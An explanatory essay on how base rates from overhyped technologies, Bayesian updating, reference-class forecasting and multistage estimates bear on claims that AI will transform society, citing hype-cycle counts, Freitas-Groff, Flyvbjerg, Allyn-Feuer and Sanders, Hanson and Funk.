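# How far the record of overhyped technologies should discount claims about transformative AI

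## What happened to earlier technologies that were expected to change the world

Artificial intelligence (AI) is one of many technologies that prominent people have expected to change the world. Earlier examples include railways, nuclear fusion, the internet, nanotechnology and 3D printing. Railways and the internet reorganized whole economies. Fusion has yet to power a grid, and most homes do not have the 3D printer that people once expected every home to have.

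A familiar argument holds that most technologies heralded as world-changing have disappointed, that AI is heralded in the same way, and that claims about AI should therefore be discounted. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it leaves out the size of the discount, which depends on how often earlier technologies fell short and on what counts as falling short. The boldest claims concern *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The record of failed technologies may bear on those claims differently than on a sales forecast.

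A *heralded technology* is one that prominent people publicly expected, before the outcome was clear, to change society or the economy. A forecaster compares a new case with a *reference class* of past cases, and the *base rate* is the share of those cases that had a given outcome. A *realization rate* is one kind of base rate, the share of heralded technologies, or of claims about them, that met a stated definition of success by a stated deadline.

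The *outside view* forecasts from the record of similar cases, while the *inside view* forecasts from the details of the case at hand. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo drew this distinction. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), they argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, which makes their forecasts too optimistic. The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* gives the example of a team designing a school curriculum, which can estimate its finishing date from its own plans and talents or find out how long other teams took. Kahneman had been on such a team, and the comparison with other teams gave a grim forecast that proved very accurate. He later wrote in McKinsey Quarterly that the accuracy was surely a fluke, and that the outside view gives a roughly correct answer only if the reference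 class, the set of similar cases, is properly chosen.

Forecasters usually use a base rate as their *prior*, the probability they give a claim before considering a piece of evidence. The *posterior* is the probability they give it afterwards. How much the probability changes depends on the evidence's *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For example, if strong early sales occur in six of ten cases where a technology later succeeds and two of ten where it fails, their likelihood ratio is three. The *discount* is the proportion by which a forecaster reduces a claimed probability or effect. Someone who hears that a technology has a 50% chance of transforming the economy, and settles on 10%, has applied a discount of 80%.

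### Four levels of success

Carbon nanotubes show that whether a technology succeeded depends on the promise it is measured against. Funk (2019) reports in *What's Behind Technological Hype?* that the US National Science Foundation forecast in 2001 that nanotechnology would be worth $1 trillion by 2015. In 2019 the market for its most-hyped forms, graphene and carbon nanotubes, was far below $5 billion. The comparison is a little unfair because the forecast covered a whole field and the market figure covers two materials. Still, companies do make and sell nanotubes, so the material succeeded by the standard of a modest promise.

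The lowest level of success for a new technology is a product that sells. The next is wide adoption, which cloud computing and social media reached. A *general-purpose technology* goes further, spreading through most of the economy and prompting further inventions, as electricity did. The highest level is change on the scale of the industrial revolution, which AI would have to bring about for claims that it will be transformative to be true.

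For any fixed list of technologies, the realization rate can only fall or stay level as the bar rises from wide use to transforming society, because any technology that remade society was also widely used. People arguing about AI often overlook this. A sceptic who cites the failure rate for wide adoption against a claim about transformation is, if anything, understating the case, because the failure rate for transformation on the same list must be at least as high. The reverse mistake is to cite the rarity of industrial revolutions against a claim that AI will be a profitable and widely used product.

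Calculating a rate also requires a deadline for judging each technology. Gwern observes in *Timing Technology* that technological forecasts are often right about what will happen but much worse about when. Speech recognition appeared close to maturity in 1995, on the first of the technology charts described in the next paragraphs, but took decades more. Anyone who scored that chart in 2000 would have counted speech recognition as a failure.

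### Counts built on Gartner's hype cycle

Several attempts to count successful technologies rely on the Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies, a chart that the research firm Gartner has published since 1995. It places dozens of technologies along a curve of public expectations. The curve climbs from a trigger, such as a breakthrough or a product launch, to a "peak of inflated expectations", drops into a "trough of disillusionment" and then rises gently to a plateau where the technology is in productive use. Gartner offers the chart to help companies judge risk, so that they don't adopt a technology too early or give up on it too soon. Enthusiasts often take it to mean that success will follow a slump.

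David Gerard, a critic of cryptocurrency, traces the hype cycle curve to a 1992 magazine article by Howard Fosdick, who had noticed that publicity for an invention peaks well before the invention is useful to a company's computing department. Fosdick did not quantify the pattern or assume that every technology would recover after the peak. Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn adapted his graph in 1995.

Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, found no review of how the old hype cycle charts had held up, so he did one in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). He examined every edition from 2000 to 2016 and concluded that the median technology does not follow the cycle. He argued that people believe in the cycle because they unconsciously remember old predictions as better than they were, and because they see successful technologies around them but not the failed ones. The 1995 chart included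 both a success, object-oriented programming, which is now commonplace, and a failure, "emergent computing", which disappeared.

The Economist extended Mullany's work in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024), using Gartner's data and its own calculations. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation through excitement and despondency to wide adoption, and that six in ten of those that reach despondency do not recover.

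The one-fifth figure counts only the technologies that fell into the trough and recovered, so it does not show that four out of five heralded technologies fail. It leaves out successes such as cloud computing, which by The Economist's own account went almost straight up with no euphoria or bust, and solar power and social media, which did much the same. If four in ten of the technologies that enter the trough come out again, and those survivors make up a fifth of all the technologies, then about half of all the technologies entered the trough. The other half includes smooth successes, quiet disappearances and cases still open, in unknown proportions. The share that reached wide adoption is therefore above a fifth, possibly well above it.

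A second tally, *The Fog of Technology* (Dahlen, 2025), reports that only 18% of technologies on the hype cycle reach the adoption phase. The cycle tracks up to 47 technologies in a given year, typically for a year and a half each, and those that succeed can take 11 years or more to go from inception to adoption. The tally is a blog post that gives few details of its method. Its agreement with The Economist should not count as independent evidence, because both follow technologies through the hype cycle.

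A more serious difficulty is that some technologies counted as failures may not have failed. By Dahlen's time spans, success can take 11 years, so a technology that first appeared in 2018 may still succeed. A technology that leaves the chart after eighteen months has not necessarily failed either, because analysts may have renamed it, folded it into a broader category or lost interest. AI itself would have been hard to classify for most of its history. It had a boom in the 1960s and slumps in the 1970s and 1990s, and as late as 2020 research interest was declining, as The Economist notes. Someone counting in 1975 or 1995 could have recorded it as a technology that went from boom to bust and did not recover.

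The choice of entries also matters, because Gartner's analysts pick technologies that interest corporate buyers, and many of these are software trends that nobody expected to change the world. Their failures are weak evidence about technologies that were expected to do so. Some large successes also hardly appear on the charts before they have succeeded. Gerard points out that the smartphone turned up in 2006 already on the upward slope after the trough, without ever having had a peak. A list like this can miss successes that nobody predicted, which is a serious problem for estimating how often new technologies turn out to be important but matters little for judging how far to trust predictions that they will.

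*Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites a 2020 study by Kaivo-Oja of 151 emerging technologies, most of which did follow the general shape of the cycle, moving through all five stages before they became widely accepted. This is hard to reconcile with Mullany's findings. The results may differ partly because the curve has no units on its vertical axis, which makes it easy to fit a technology to it loosely, and partly because of the sample, since technologies that ended in wide acceptance cannot supply a failure rate. The figures from Mullany and The Economist deserve more weight here because both at least tried to follow technologies forward from their first appearance, which is the right way to estimate a base rate.

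### A list of breakthroughs without a score

MIT Technology Review publishes a better list of technologies that were heralded in the strict sense, having named ten "breakthrough technologies" a year since 2001. Duarte and Zhang (2025), in *techno-optimism and the flop*, explain that the experts who choose them use loose criteria but always ask whether the technology could change our lives. By the time of their essay, the list had about 240 entries. *Flipping Flops*, MIT's announcement of an editorial that grew out of a course on the subject, says that some proved world-changing and others failed. Neither text gives a percentage for either group.

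A percentage would be hard to produce because some cases are difficult to classify. A few picks clearly failed. Phones with 3D interfaces (2010) did not catch on, and self-driving cars advanced without the car-to-car communication that the magazine picked in 2015. Other cases are less clear. Project Loon, also a 2015 pick, was Google's plan to bring the internet to remote regions. Google closed it in 2021, but the satellite service Starlink now does the job Loon was meant to do, so the pick succeeded if it is judged by its purpose rather than by the device. Natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, was on the first list in 2001. Duarte and Zhang place it among the technologies that may not have succeeded much alone but became a foundation for later ones. Claims about AI are usually better judged by purpose, because most people who expect AI to transform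 the economy do not much care which program does it.

### Freitas-Groff's count of transformative inventions

A technology can be widely adopted without causing an industrial revolution. The only count that uses this highest standard is in Zach Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023). *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* is about the danger from superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people across the full range of mental work. Freitas-Groff cites Kahneman and Lovallo's judgment that the outside view, applied with the same skill as the inside view, is much more likely to give a realistic estimate, then looks for past cases that might supply one.

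Freitas-Groff assembled six reference classes: species much more capable than those around them, known threats of human extinction, governments and corporations, earlier inventions, AI systems to date, and defective products. Depending on how he combined the classes, his estimate of the probability that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and his estimate of the share of present human resources that AGI would come to control ranged from 5% to 60%. He calls the work rough and non-academic, and offers the figures as a starting point.

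The part on inventions starts from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions. Freitas-Groff picked out every invention for which he could construct a story about how it would fundamentally alter the world, and sorted these into fairly distinct categories. He then counted how many actual transformations there had been, taking the industrial revolution and the invention of writing as his standard. To turn the counts into a probability he used the formula

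(number of transformations + ½) ÷ (number of inventions + 1).

Adding 0.5 to the number of transformations and 1 to the number of categories follows from the Jeffreys prior, a standard starting assumption for estimating an unknown rate. It is equivalent to adding half a success and half a failure to the record, which keeps the estimate from being exactly zero or one when there are few cases. With invented numbers, two transformations among 13 categories would give an estimate of 2.5 ÷ 14, or 17.9%, compared with 15.4% without the prior.

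He estimated the chance of transformation within fifty years at 17.8% for potentially transformative inventions and 1.25% for any historic invention. His weighted average of the two was 13.7%, which implies that he gave the higher figure three times the weight of the lower. A geometric mean, which is more sensitive to the lower figure, came to 9.2%. He also calculated the highest true rate at which the observed record would still have a likelihood of at least 1%. This was 53.7% for potentially transformative inventions and 5.1% for inventions in general.

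The higher estimate is fourteen times the lower because they count different inventions in the denominator, and this choice is the weakest part of the method. Freitas-Groff wrote the stories of world-changing potential himself, knowing how the inventions had turned out. In hindsight, it is easier to imagine that people expected a great deal of the steam engine than to recall the hopes for an invention long forgotten. A public timeline of inventions has the same bias, because editors rarely list inventions that came to nothing. Both effects push the rate up. There is also no record of anyone predicting that an invention like writing would change the world, so its success is not evidence of how reliable such predictions are. The 17.8% figure is the share of inventions that look potentially transformative today that did prove transformative, which is different from the share of technologies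 that fulfilled predictions made about them at the time.

What counts as "transformative" is also subjective, as Freitas-Groff acknowledges, and with so few successes, each judgment changes the estimate a lot. In the hypothetical example of 13 categories, counting one more invention as transformative would raise the estimate from 17.9% to 25%, and counting one fewer would lower it to 10.7%.

His estimates for transformation within ten years, 19.5% and 1.4%, are higher than those for fifty years. This would be impossible if both covered the same inventions, because any invention that transformed the world within ten years also did so within fifty. The two calculations must therefore use different sets of inventions, perhaps because some have a ten-year record but are too recent to have a fifty-year one. The figures should not serve as evidence about how fast transformations arrive.

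Freitas-Groff expects the estimates for transformation to be about right, or perhaps a little low, because further information suggests that superhuman AI would be transformative. He may be right, but that information belongs to the inside view, and a forecaster who uses it to raise the base rate and later treats it as new evidence would be counting it twice.

His 17.8% is very close to The Economist's fifth and Dahlen's 18% only by coincidence, and the three figures together don't show that about one heralded technology in five "works". The Economist's and Dahlen's figures concern wide adoption among technologies that analysts were watching, while his concerns the remaking of civilization by inventions that one researcher selected in retrospect. If all three were calculated from the same list, his would have to be lower, probably much lower. The table covers only two of the four levels because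 none of these counts gives a rate for products that merely sell or for general-purpose technologies.

| Count | Rate | Level of success | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, all breakthrough technologies | about 20% | Wide adoption after a boom and a slump | None stated |
| The Economist, technologies in the trough | about 40% | Recovery from the slump | None stated |
| Dahlen, hype-cycle technologies | 18% | Wide adoption | None stated; successes can take 11 years or more |
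| Freitas-Groff, potentially transformative inventions | 17.8% | Change on the scale of the industrial revolution | 50 years |
| Freitas-Groff, any historic invention | 1.25% | Change on the scale of the industrial revolution | 50 years |
| Freitas-Groff, weighted mean | 13.7% | Change on the scale of the industrial revolution | 50 years |

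## How to turn a base rate into a discount

Suppose someone claims that AI has a 90% chance of transforming society within fifty years. Freitas-Groff's weighted rate for inventions, rounded to 14%, can serve as a prior for that claim, despite its faults. A forecaster who knew nothing that set AI apart from the other inventions would stay at 14%, which is 84% lower than the claimed 90%. Most forecasters know more, and they can use Bayes' rule to make the discount smaller or larger.

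### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is simplest in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 14% means odds of 14 to 86, or 0.163. Then

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Dividing the posterior odds by one plus themselves gives the posterior probability, and the discount is

1 − (posterior probability ÷ claimed probability).

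With a likelihood ratio of 3, the odds rise from 0.163 to 0.488, which is a probability of 0.488 ÷ 1.488, or 33%. That is a 64% discount on the claimed 90%. The table repeats the calculation for other ratios and for a prior of 1.25%, Freitas-Groff's rate for any historic invention. The ratios are illustrative and do not come from measurements of AI.

| Likelihood ratio | Posterior, 14% prior | Discount on a 90% claim | Posterior, 1.25% prior | Discount on a 90% claim |
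|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 84% | 1.25% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 64% | 4% | 96% |
| 10 | 62% | 31% | 11% | 88% |
| 30 | 83% | 8% | 28% | 69% |

Even strong evidence, with a ratio of 10, leaves a discount of 31% with one prior and 88% with the other. Two people can therefore agree about everything AI has done so far and still disagree about the discount because they started from different reference classes. Evidence can also increase a discount. A sign that is three times as common among failures has a ratio of one third, which lowers the 14% prior to 5% and raises the discount to 94%.

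The rule also works backwards. Anyone who accepts the 14% prior and still puts the probability at 90% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 55, or 711 if the prior is 1.25%. A claimant who can't point to evidence that strong has to lower the 90% or explain why the reference class is wrong.

People often ignore the prior. *On the Psychology of Prediction*, by Kahneman and Amos Tversky, describes studies in which both naive and sophisticated subjects judged outcomes by how well they matched an impression of the case, with little or no regard for how common those outcomes were. A forecaster who assigns a high probability to transformative AI just because AI resembles electricity is making this mistake.

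### What the claimant's own figure is worth

The claimed 90% and the base rate of 14% are competing estimates of the probability of the same event, so they should not be multiplied as if they were the probabilities of two successive steps. Multiplying them gives 12.6%, which is lower than the base rate, so a confident prediction of success would make success less likely than no prediction at all. The result could also never exceed 14%, whatever the evidence, because a claimed probability cannot exceed 100%.

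The claimant's estimate of 90% is evidence of success only if similar claimants give that estimate more often for technologies that succeed than for those that fail. Its likelihood ratio is the share of successes that received the estimate divided by the share of failures that received it. If a promoter gives every product a 90% chance, the ratio is one and the estimate adds no information.

Some forecasters' stated confidence needs no discount. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) cites studies of weather forecasters who gave ranges for the next day's temperature. The temperature fell outside those ranges almost exactly as often as the forecasters said it would. Most people do much worse. When they give a range that they are 98% sure contains the right answer, it typically does so less than 75% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky attribute the weather forecasters' accuracy to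 repetition and prompt feedback, and nobody forecasting an industrial revolution has had either.

Even an honest and well-informed claimant's estimate may add little to a forecast. If the reference class consists of heralded technologies, every member had confident backers, and the base rate already reflects how often they were right. A claimant may also have based the 90% on the same sales figures that the forecaster plans to use separately, and using both would count the sales twice.

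### Estimating a likelihood ratio from history

For any other sign, such as rapid early adoption, the likelihood ratio is the share of past successes that showed the sign at the same stage, divided by the share of past failures that did. In an invented record of 14 heralded technologies, two succeeded. Three years after launch, both successes and four of the 12 failures had ten million users, so the ratio is 100% ÷ 33%, or 3. Bayes' rule then gives a technology with ten million users at that stage a 33% chance of success, which matches the direct count of two successes among six such technologies.

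Comparing technologies at the same stage matters because successful ones gain users, revenue and admirers as they mature. Comparing failures at three years with successes at thirty would make almost any sign appear decisive. The record also has to include failures. Someone who studies only railways, electricity and the internet may find that all three spread quickly, but won't learn how many disappointing technologies did too.

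Two successes are also too few to show that every success has the sign. One remedy is the adjustment Freitas-Groff used for his base rates, which adds half a success and half a failure to each count. The share of successes with the sign becomes 2.5 ÷ 3, or 83%, the share of failures becomes 4.5 ÷ 13, or 35%, and the ratio falls from 3 to 2.4. Even a perfect sign, appearing in both successes and none of the failures, would have adjusted shares of 83% and 3.8%, for a ratio of about 22. By this method, a record of 14 cases with two successes can't support a ratio of 30 for any sign. A forecaster who wants to use a ratio that high needs a longer record, or an argument from the details of AI that would be convincing without the historical data.

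### Evidence that overlaps

AI has several encouraging signs at once, and it is natural to multiply their ratios. Suppose high usage, high revenue and heavy investment each have a ratio of 3 when taken alone. Their product is 27, which raises a prior of 14% to 81% and cuts the discount on a 90% claim to 9%.

This is legitimate only if the signs are independent within each group: among technologies that will succeed, and among those that will fail, knowing that one has many users doesn't help predict its revenue. In practice, users bring in revenue, and investors fund products because they have seen the users and the revenue, so treating the three signs as separate evidence counts much of the same information more than once.

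The correct method counts only what each sign adds once the earlier ones are known. Suppose that, among technologies with many users, 80% of the successes and 60% of the failures had high revenue. High revenue then multiplies the odds of success by only 1.33. If investment multiplies them by a further 1.1 once users and revenue are known, the combined ratio is 3 × 1.33 × 1.1, or 4.4. The posterior is 42% instead of 81%, and the discount is 54%.

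These figures are also invented, but in general, multiplying the signs' separate ratios exaggerates the evidence when the signs tend to occur together for reasons unrelated to success. The order in which the signs are considered doesn't affect the total, though it changes how much each one appears to contribute. A sign can even count against a technology given the others. For example, weak revenue may be normal for a young product but a bad sign for one with hundreds of millions of users.

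### How much a small record can support

The base rate is also an estimate, usually from a handful of cases. A *beta distribution* shows how plausible each possible value of an unknown rate is, and updating it requires only addition. If a forecaster starts with Beta(a, b) and observes x successes in n cases, the updated distribution is Beta(x + a, n − x + b), with a mean of (x + a) ÷ (n + a + b). With the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), two successes in 14 cases give Beta(2.5, 12.5), which has a mean of 2.5 ÷ 15, or about 17%.

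That 17% is very uncertain. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) tabulates 95% intervals for the Jeffreys prior, and for two successes in 14 the interval runs from 3.1% to 38.5%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 would raise the bottom of that range to 24% and the top to 86%, so the discount on a 90% claim could be anywhere from 4% to 73%. Doubling the record to four successes in 28 would still leave an interval from 5% to 30.5%.

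A forecaster who needs one number can still put the mean into Bayes' rule. If the likelihood ratio is known, the width of the interval doesn't affect the posterior, which is 67% for a ratio of 10. The width does indicate how easily another case or two could change that number, so a discount quoted to the nearest percentage point, as in the table of worked examples, is far more precise than such a short record can justify.

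The interval also accounts for chance alone. It is reliable only if the 14 cases are a fair sample and are classified correctly, and existing counts of technologies have problems with both sampling and classification. One response is to average several reference classes.

### Claims about size

Many claims about AI concern how large an effect will be, so there is no single probability to correct. For these, Kahneman and Tversky proposed a procedure in five steps. The forecaster chooses a reference class, estimates the distribution of outcomes in it, and takes the expert's intuitive estimate for the case at hand. The next step is to assess how well estimates of this kind have predicted outcomes. The last pulls the estimate toward the class average:

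corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (expert's estimate − class average).

Here ρ is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes. The expert's estimate needs no adjustment if past predictions have been perfect (ρ = 1), but if they have been worthless (ρ = 0), the best estimate is the average, however impressive the case looks.

Their example is a publisher who expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when books of its type sell 4,000 on average. He has no record from which to calculate ρ, but believes he could pick which of two manuscripts will sell more 80% of the time. Guessing would get 50% right, so Kahneman and Tversky rescale the 80% to 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 0.6, as a rough substitute for ρ. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800 copies, a discount of 27%.

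The same arithmetic applies to growth forecasts. If someone expects AI to add ten percentage points to annual economic growth, comparable technologies added one point on average, and ρ is 0.3, the corrected figure is 3.7 points and the discount is 63%. All three inputs are invented, and ρ is the hardest to supply for AI because so few forecasts of this kind have been settled. Kahneman and Tversky warn that experts tend to overestimate ρ, since hindsight makes outcomes seem more predictable than they were and people remember the strong first impressions that proved right. They also suggest changing the quantity being forecast so that dissimilar cases can be compared. For example, development costs differ enormously between technologies, but percentage cost overruns are comparable. For AI, the equivalent would be the ratio of the eventual effect to the promised one.

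This procedure almost never predicts anything exceptional, and an expert could object that transformative AI would be exceptional by definition. Kahneman and Tversky accept that description but answer that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly calling many others exceptional, which in most situations does more harm than good. That is a good reason to correct the central estimate, but not to ignore the extremes. By their formula, the range of likely outcomes for one case is √(1 − ρ²) times as wide as the range for the whole class, or 92% as wide when ρ is 0.4. A forecaster who cuts a claimed effect by more than half should therefore keep nearly the full spread of outcomes around the new figure, including the very large ones.

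Kahneman and Tversky described the procedure as a suggestion that nobody had systematically evaluated. Governments have since adopted a related method for construction budgets. The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi produced a set of percentage "uplifts" for the UK Department for Transport, which began using them in 2004 (Flyvbjerg, *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, 2006). Flyvbjerg collected the cost overruns of completed projects, including 172 roads, and worked out how much a planner would have had to add to the original estimate to stay within budget at a chosen level of risk. A road estimated at £100 million gets a budget of £115 million if the funder accepts a 50% chance of an overrun, and £132 million if the funder accepts only 20%. For rail the uplifts are 40% and 57%. Planners in the Netherlands, Hong Kong, Denmark and Switzerland have also used the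 method, according to *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016*.

An uplift corrects a claim about cost in the way a discount corrects a claim about benefits. Flyvbjerg also has figures for benefits. Passenger numbers on new railways were on average 51.4% below the forecast, while traffic on new roads was 9.5% above it. A planner who applied the railway discount to a road would therefore have made a fairly good forecast much worse.

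Flyvbjerg allows managers to add less than the standard uplift to a cost estimate only if they have evidence that they estimate costs significantly better than their colleagues did on past projects. The promoters of a tram line in Edinburgh had added 25% to a base cost of £255 million. Reviewers applied the standard 57% instead, which gave £400 million, and found the case for a smaller allowance weak. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) warns that adjusting the uplift without objective evidence may reintroduce optimism. The argument that AI is different from earlier technologies should meet the same standard. It may be correct, but it should reduce the discount only to the extent that its evidence is more likely if the claims about transformative AI are true than if they are false.

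AI is a harder case than roads in most other respects. The reference class for roads contains 172 completed projects, while there have been far fewer industrial revolutions to compare AI with. Flyvbjerg also concedes that a reference class is hard to choose for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view may miss unprecedented outcomes.

### Multiplying many stages

Some forecasters try to correct a bold claim without a base rate, by listing everything that would have to happen for it to come true and multiplying the probabilities. The best-known example for AI is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in an Open Philanthropy contest. It defines transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at or below human cost, which it puts at $25 an hour. Each of its ten probabilities assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

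| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% |
| Massive growth in chip and power production | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No derailment by delays that AI itself causes | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
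| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
| No derailment by severe depression | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

This method corrects an error in how people judge combined risks. Kahneman and Tversky point out that a building is finished on time only if there are no strikes, late deliveries or unusual weather. Each problem is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be substantial, and people don't intuitively add up the risks properly. A vivid story about how AI will transform the economy can hide a long list of requirements in the same way.

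Some AI forecasters distrust this method. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky criticises the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by listing six stages and giving each one 50%. After Trump had passed four of them, that logic implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Yudkowsky argues that people fail to imagine how much they would have learned by the time the early stages succeeded. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than anyone thought, so the fifth should get much more than 50%. He adds that people overlook other routes to the same outcome and favour middling probabilities, so a long enough list will make anything seem improbable. Commenters on his essay defended the method, and one recalled that top forecasters in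 the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, used it all the time.

Small errors at each of ten steps can greatly change the final estimate. If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had overestimated the chance of failure by a factor of two at every step, so that 60% should have been 80% and 16% should have been 58%, the chance of all ten steps succeeding would be 12% instead of 0.4%. The title of an EA Forum post on disjunctive arguments suggests that the opposite error is also possible. Someone who lists ten independent ways for AI to transform the world and gives each a 10% chance gets a 65% chance that at least one will happen, but with 5% each the chance is 40%.

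Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the complaint about correlation. In the forum discussion of their paper, they agreed that AI progress, running costs and the need for chips are "massively correlated", and said they had allowed for this. For example, their 46% for chip production is the probability in a world already on course for transformative AGI, and it would have been much lower without that condition. They also concede that multiplying any ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low result, but they maintain that their framework is fair. An outsider would find it hard to check whether they raised the later probabilities enough, but using conditional probabilities is in principle the right way to handle correlation.

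Conditional probabilities don't answer the objection that transformative AGI could arrive by other routes. A commenter named Paul raised it in the discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, the forum version of the paper, and called its case "unnecessarily conjunctive". He compared it to asking whether the sum of five random quantities will be above average and requiring all five to be above average. The chance of that is 1 in 32, although the sum itself has an even chance. In the same way, unusually efficient algorithms could make up for a shortage of chips, and more capable AI could manage with worse robots. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they were multiplying conditional probabilities, and Paul answered, correctly, that this didn't help. Even if every conditional probability is accurate, their product is the chance that all ten steps happen, which is too low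 an estimate if transformative AGI could arrive without one of them.

Their defence is stronger for the last five steps than for the first five, which alone bring the total down to about 1%. They explained that the 70% for war is the chance that no war delays AGI beyond 2043, not the chance that there is no war. On that definition the step is necessary, because a delay beyond 2043 means failure by 2043. The estimates date from June 2023, so anyone who uses them now should first revise each one for developments in AI since then.

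Lowering a claimed probability of 90% to 0.4% would be a discount of more than 99%. That discount shouldn't be applied to claims that AI will cause an industrial revolution, because AI could cause one without doing nearly all human work for $25 an hour. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they would have given higher probabilities for a looser definition, such as AI that more than doubles world output. They also say they expect AI to change human life and work enormously over the coming decades.

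## The case for a large discount

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reached a discount of more than 99% by listing the obstacles in AI's way. The historical record can also produce a large discount. First, few heralded technologies have transformed society, so the prior is low. Second, people could have cited the same kinds of evidence for technologies that disappointed as they now cite for AI, so the likelihood ratio is close to one and the evidence should barely change a forecaster's estimate. A forecaster who starts at 14% and hears a claim of 90% therefore stays near 14%, which is a discount of nearly 84%.

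A commenter in *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, applied this reasoning to alarm about AI. The commenter argued that people have predicted harm from perhaps thousands of technologies and that nearly all of these predictions proved exaggerated or false, so predictions of an AI catastrophe will very probably fail too. The commenter added that the dispute depends on whether AI is special. The economist Robin Hanson, the technology consultant Jeffrey Funk and the web developer Maciej Cegłowski have each given reasons to doubt that it is.

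### Hanson on automation booms

Hanson made his case in a post called "This Time Isn't Different", which Afflictor's *We Remain A Very Long Way From Being Able To Automate All Jobs* quotes at length. In each boom, he wrote, many people "loudly declare high expectations" and warn that machines will soon put everyone out of work, but this never happens, and machines keep displacing workers at a "pretty slow & steady rate". When the columnist David Brooks argued that this time was different because of cheaper hardware, better algorithms and more data, Hanson answered that most previous booms had all three.

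That answer is a claim about the likelihood ratio. If every past failure had cheaper hardware, better algorithms and more data, then 100% of failures showed these improvements. The share of successes that showed them can't be higher, so the ratio can't exceed one.

Hanson also discounts impressive demonstrations. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he counted earlier booms in the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s, and said that demos were "the primary thing people point to" in each. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that had recently amazed people, seemed to him similar in size to earlier advances in computing.

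The argument depends on how broadly one describes the evidence. Every boom has impressive demos, so they can't be used to distinguish successes from failures, but the amount of paid work that machines take over might be. Hanson accepts this and has said how much automation would change his mind. *This AI boom will also bust* considers a 2013 estimate by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne that 47% of US jobs were at risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Hanson replied that even if self-driving vehicles displaced most drivers within a few decades, the pace would be normal by historical standards. For the pace to be clearly abnormal, automation would have to displace another ten occupations of that size in the same period.

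AI has not come close to causing mass job displacement so far. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* describes early signs of disruption, including a 13% decline that a Stanford study found in early-career jobs in the most exposed occupations. But mass displacement would be a late sign of transformation. It would probably be absent in the first years of a boom whether or not the technology later transformed the economy, so its absence now is weak evidence for either side.

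One argument in the same post has aged badly. Hanson compared machine learning to an innovation that improves only the largest pipes, because most firms had small prediction problems that simple statistics could solve. That reasonably described the prediction software of the time, but people use today's language models for small tasks as well as large ones.

His timeline has also lost some of its support. In 2019 he thought human-level AI was at least a century away. He preferred to ask researchers how far their own specialty had come in twenty years and extrapolate from that, because their answers to broader questions were inconsistent. In one survey, they expected it to take about twice as long for most people to lose their jobs as for computers to be able to do almost everything. He also relied on experienced AI researchers, who were saying "We're not close."

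Many experts no longer say that. According to the Cato Institute's *AI must we act now*, hundreds of economists, AI researchers and industry figures have signed a statement that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) cites the programmer Andrej Karpathy, who said in October 2025 that AI agents would need another decade to work properly. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he called them "some powerful alien tool".

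Hanson bet that OpenAI's GPT models would bring in less than $1 billion from customers before 2025, and Metaculus' *Will Robin Hanson win a bet* (2020) resolved against him. The bet concerned whether a product would sell, the lowest of the four levels of success, so losing it doesn't refute his view of jobs or growth. But the loss does show that expecting this boom to resemble earlier ones can lead to a bad forecast.

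Hanson doesn't seem to have changed his mind about the larger claim. In comments from around 2025 on his blog, Overcoming Bias, a reader objected that AI, unlike the internet, would be a cheap substitute for human brains. The reply, apparently from Hanson, was that people had promised the same thing in every earlier automation boom. Another reader suggested a wager on unemployment or AI's economic impact at the end of the decade, and he answered, "I'd bet that they won't go far out of the usual ranges." He expects transformative AI eventually, unless a falling population stops innovation first, so his large discount applies to claims with a deadline of years or a few decades.

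### Funk on missing sales and profits

Hanson argues that the evidence for AI is too common to mean much, while Funk argues that the evidence that would matter is missing. Useful technologies should raise productivity and earn profits, but Funk pointed out in 2019 that US productivity growth had slowed since 1970 and that start-ups were losing record sums. The McKinsey Global Institute had extrapolated from the apparent success of two Alphabet subsidiaries, DeepMind and Nest Labs, to a 10% cut in the energy use of whole countries, but DeepMind lost about $580 million in 2017 and Nest lost $569 million in 2018.

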